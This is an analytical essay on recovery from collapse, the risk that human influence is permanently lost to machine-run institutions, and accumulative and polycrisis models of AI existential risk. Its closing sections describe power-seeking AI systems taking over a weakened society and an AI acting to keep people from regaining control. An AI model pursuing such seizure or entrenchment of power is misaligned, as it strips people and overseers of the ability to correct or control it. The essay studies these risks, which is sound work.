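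A shortage of fuel is one reason the loss might be permanent. Florian Jehn, in Existential Crunch's *How long until recovery after collapse?* (2024), estimates that people could go from hunting and gathering to an industrial society in about 5,000 years under good conditions, but is much less sure about the last step, industrialisation. Several regions built complex farming societies independently, but industrialisation arguably began only once, in Britain, and people have since burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. But Rodriguez notes that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also burn charcoal, and melt down scrap metal instead of mining ore. According to A Happier World, MacAskill worries that the accessible coal will not last if people keep burning it.

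People can also lose a technique even when its products survive. Rodriguez notes that builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete and did not regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still there to study. She is reassured by the number of books that exist today. But the Roman architect Vitruvius described how to make concrete in a book that survived, so a written recipe can go largely unused for centuries. In small populations, skills can also decline because most pupils end up less skilled than their teacher and there are too few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

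Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, considers both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery unlikely, though not impossible. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Belfield argues that a more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world. Humanity could regain its factories and power stations but still lose its influence under a permanent tyranny.

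### What reliance on AI changes

If AI systems stopped everywhere, people would start with some advantages over survivors of a nuclear war. Their roads, tools and libraries would be intact, and the climate would be unchanged. But almost everyone would still be alive and would need food. Without new harvests, cereal stocks would feed everyone for only about four months, whereas they would feed a tenth of the population for more than three years. The first year could therefore be deadlier than the grace period Rodriguez describes, in which a much smaller population lives on leftover supplies for one to ten years.

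Reliance on AI could also reduce the number of people who know how to survive without it. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. *The people's history of collapse*, a discussion of Luke Kemp's work, similarly argues that regions that grow one crop and trade for everything else suffer badly when long-distance trade ends. Subsistence farmers would be best placed to survive, but cheap food from automated farms might drive many of them off the land. Even if only one in a hundred of today's subsistence farmers remained, there would be at least ten million of them.

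Knowledge might be harder to replace if people stored it only in machines. Printed books can be read without electricity, and Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries worldwide, some 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. A discovery made by an AI system in 2040 might exist only on servers, and perhaps no person would ever have understood it. Survivors could do without most such discoveries, because they would need to know about germs, crop rotation and simple generators long before they needed advanced chip designs. The greater danger is that libraries would throw out their older books because everyone asked a machine instead.

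Surviving copies of AI models could make recovery faster than Rodriguez assumed. Villagers with a laptop, a solar panel and an open-weight model could describe their cracked iron and get advice on that specific problem, which no book can offer. This would partly make up for the loss of practical knowledge that people usually learn from a teacher. But computers wear out, and the villagers could not make new chips, so they would have to use the machine's remaining years to train people and write things down. If a fault in the model had caused the collapse, they would also have good reason to distrust its advice.

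Reliance on AI seems likely to increase deaths in a collapse more than it reduces the chance of eventual recovery. Relearning takes generations at most if teachers or good records survive.

### Why lost influence might not return

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a gradual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. Past governments did terrible things, but they always relied on people, so their subjects kept some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. A government that relied on machines instead could neglect those needs without collapsing, which might leave people no opportunity to regain their influence.

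A government that no longer needed its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers might also use AI to detect and stop protests before they grew. Citizens could not count on other institutions to restore their rights, because companies and governments can use their influence over each other for harm as easily as for good. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes.

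Yet people have regained power from governments that seemed permanent. In Poland, strikes in 1980 forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity, which soon had about ten million members. The government imposed martial law the next year and later banned the union. After more strikes in 1988, the government agreed to negotiate, and in June 1989 Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The Soviet Union was no longer willing to intervene, which helped.

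In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election in the Philippines. Part of the army mutinied, huge crowds blocked the tanks sent against it, and troops refused to fire. Marcos fled within days. In 1988, 56% of Chilean voters rejected another eight years of Augusto Pinochet's rule, and the head of the air force publicly acknowledged the result before the government did.

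These cases count against the idea that entrenched power is permanent, but they do not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because each government still needed people. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan did too. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for an educated population helped turn these dictatorships into democracies within about two generations. The table covers whether each method would still work if machines did nearly all the work and policing.

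| Method | Example | Why it had force | With machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Poland, 1980–89 | The state needed workers | Works only for the few people whose labour machines still need |
| Boycott | Montgomery bus boycott, 1955–56 | Most passengers were Black | Weak if people's spending is a small part of the economy |
| Refused orders | Philippines, 1986 | Soldiers would not fire on crowds | Fails unless the machines also refuse |
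| Revolt | Haiti, 1791–1804 | Rebels had numbers and captured weapons | Probably fails against an automated army |
| Vote | Chile, 1988 | Military commanders accepted the result | Works only if whoever controls the machines accepts it |

Votes and court rulings would be the most likely to survive. In Montgomery, the boycott put pressure on the bus company for more than a year, but a Supreme Court ruling ended segregation on the buses. Votes and rulings work only if those who hold force obey them, however. Engineers could try to build police machines that refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do, but this would protect people only if the government could not retrain the machines or rewrite the law.

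The people who controlled the machines might also quarrel, and one faction might offer citizens more rights in return for their support. It would have less reason to do so if citizens had no labour, money or soldiers to contribute. Foreign governments could help citizens too, as long as some of those governments still answered to their own people.

### How permanence could follow from entrenchment

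A government that lasts a very long time is not necessarily permanent. Suppose that people have a 1% chance each year of regaining their influence. After a century, the chance that they are still powerless is 37%, and after a thousand years it is about 0.004%. If r is the yearly chance and n the number of years, the general formula is

P(still powerless) = (1 − r)ⁿ

For the loss to be permanent, r, the yearly chance that people regain their influence, must be practically zero or keep falling. If r were 1% in the first decade and then halved every decade, people would have only about an 18% chance of ever regaining their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each loss of influence makes the next one easier, which gives some reason to expect a decline like this but does not show that it would continue indefinitely.

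People could regain their influence if the machines broke down. A government whose automated police and factories stopped working would need its people again, as every past government did. The collapse could kill a great many of them, but the survivors could again resist by striking and refusing orders. The loss of influence would therefore last only if the machines kept working or could repair themselves without human help.

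### Small harms that lead to a large shock

The two routes could also combine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until one further shock causes a permanent collapse.

Suppose that only a once-in-1,000-years shock could make a society collapse. If unemployment, cyberattacks and distrust weaken it until a once-in-50-years shock is enough, collapse becomes twenty times as likely in any given year, even though none of those harms was a catastrophe in itself. Dependence on AI could weaken society in the same way by leaving it with fewer fallbacks.

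Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

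Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection might spread a collapse to every country, but it doesn't explain why the collapse would be permanent. Power cuts end when people repair the grid, and distrust may fade as a new generation grows up. The loss would be permanent only if some damage outlasted the crisis, such as a ruined climate or the death of nearly everyone who could teach essential skills.

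*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales 2025) develops a related idea that doesn't require a collapse. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In Bales's model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact to make the total much worse than their sum, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that these claims are plausible enough to investigate, and focuses on how things could go wrong rather than on how AI might help.

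The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust governments. COVID-19, for example, left Britain's health system with little spare capacity. Wealthy people may not notice the damage or have much reason to repair it if they can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes. Disinformation can keep everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong. Bales acknowledges that one harm can also help prevent others, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to regulation.

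Bales describes three ways in which a polycrisis could become existential. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power. Competing groups could hand most decisions to AI systems until nobody was steering society. Power-seeking AI systems could take over a society too weak and divided to stop them.

Bales says that concentrated power and the loss of control to competing systems would be existential only if they persisted. Concentrated power would persist only if the powerful survived rivalries, succession disputes and their own mistakes indefinitely, and the loss of control would persist only if every later attempt to agree on limits to AI failed. Bales gives reasons why such attempts would be difficult, including deskilling and the risk that any group that gave up AI would fall behind, but these reasons do not show that every attempt would fail, even over many centuries.

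A permanent loss is easiest to explain in the case of a takeover, because an AI system that wanted to keep control could try to stop people from ever regaining it. But a takeover also requires the most doubtful assumptions about what AI systems will want and be able to do. Bales argues that a polycrisis would make those assumptions less demanding, since a system that already ran much of a weakened society would need less ability, and take less risk, to seize the rest.
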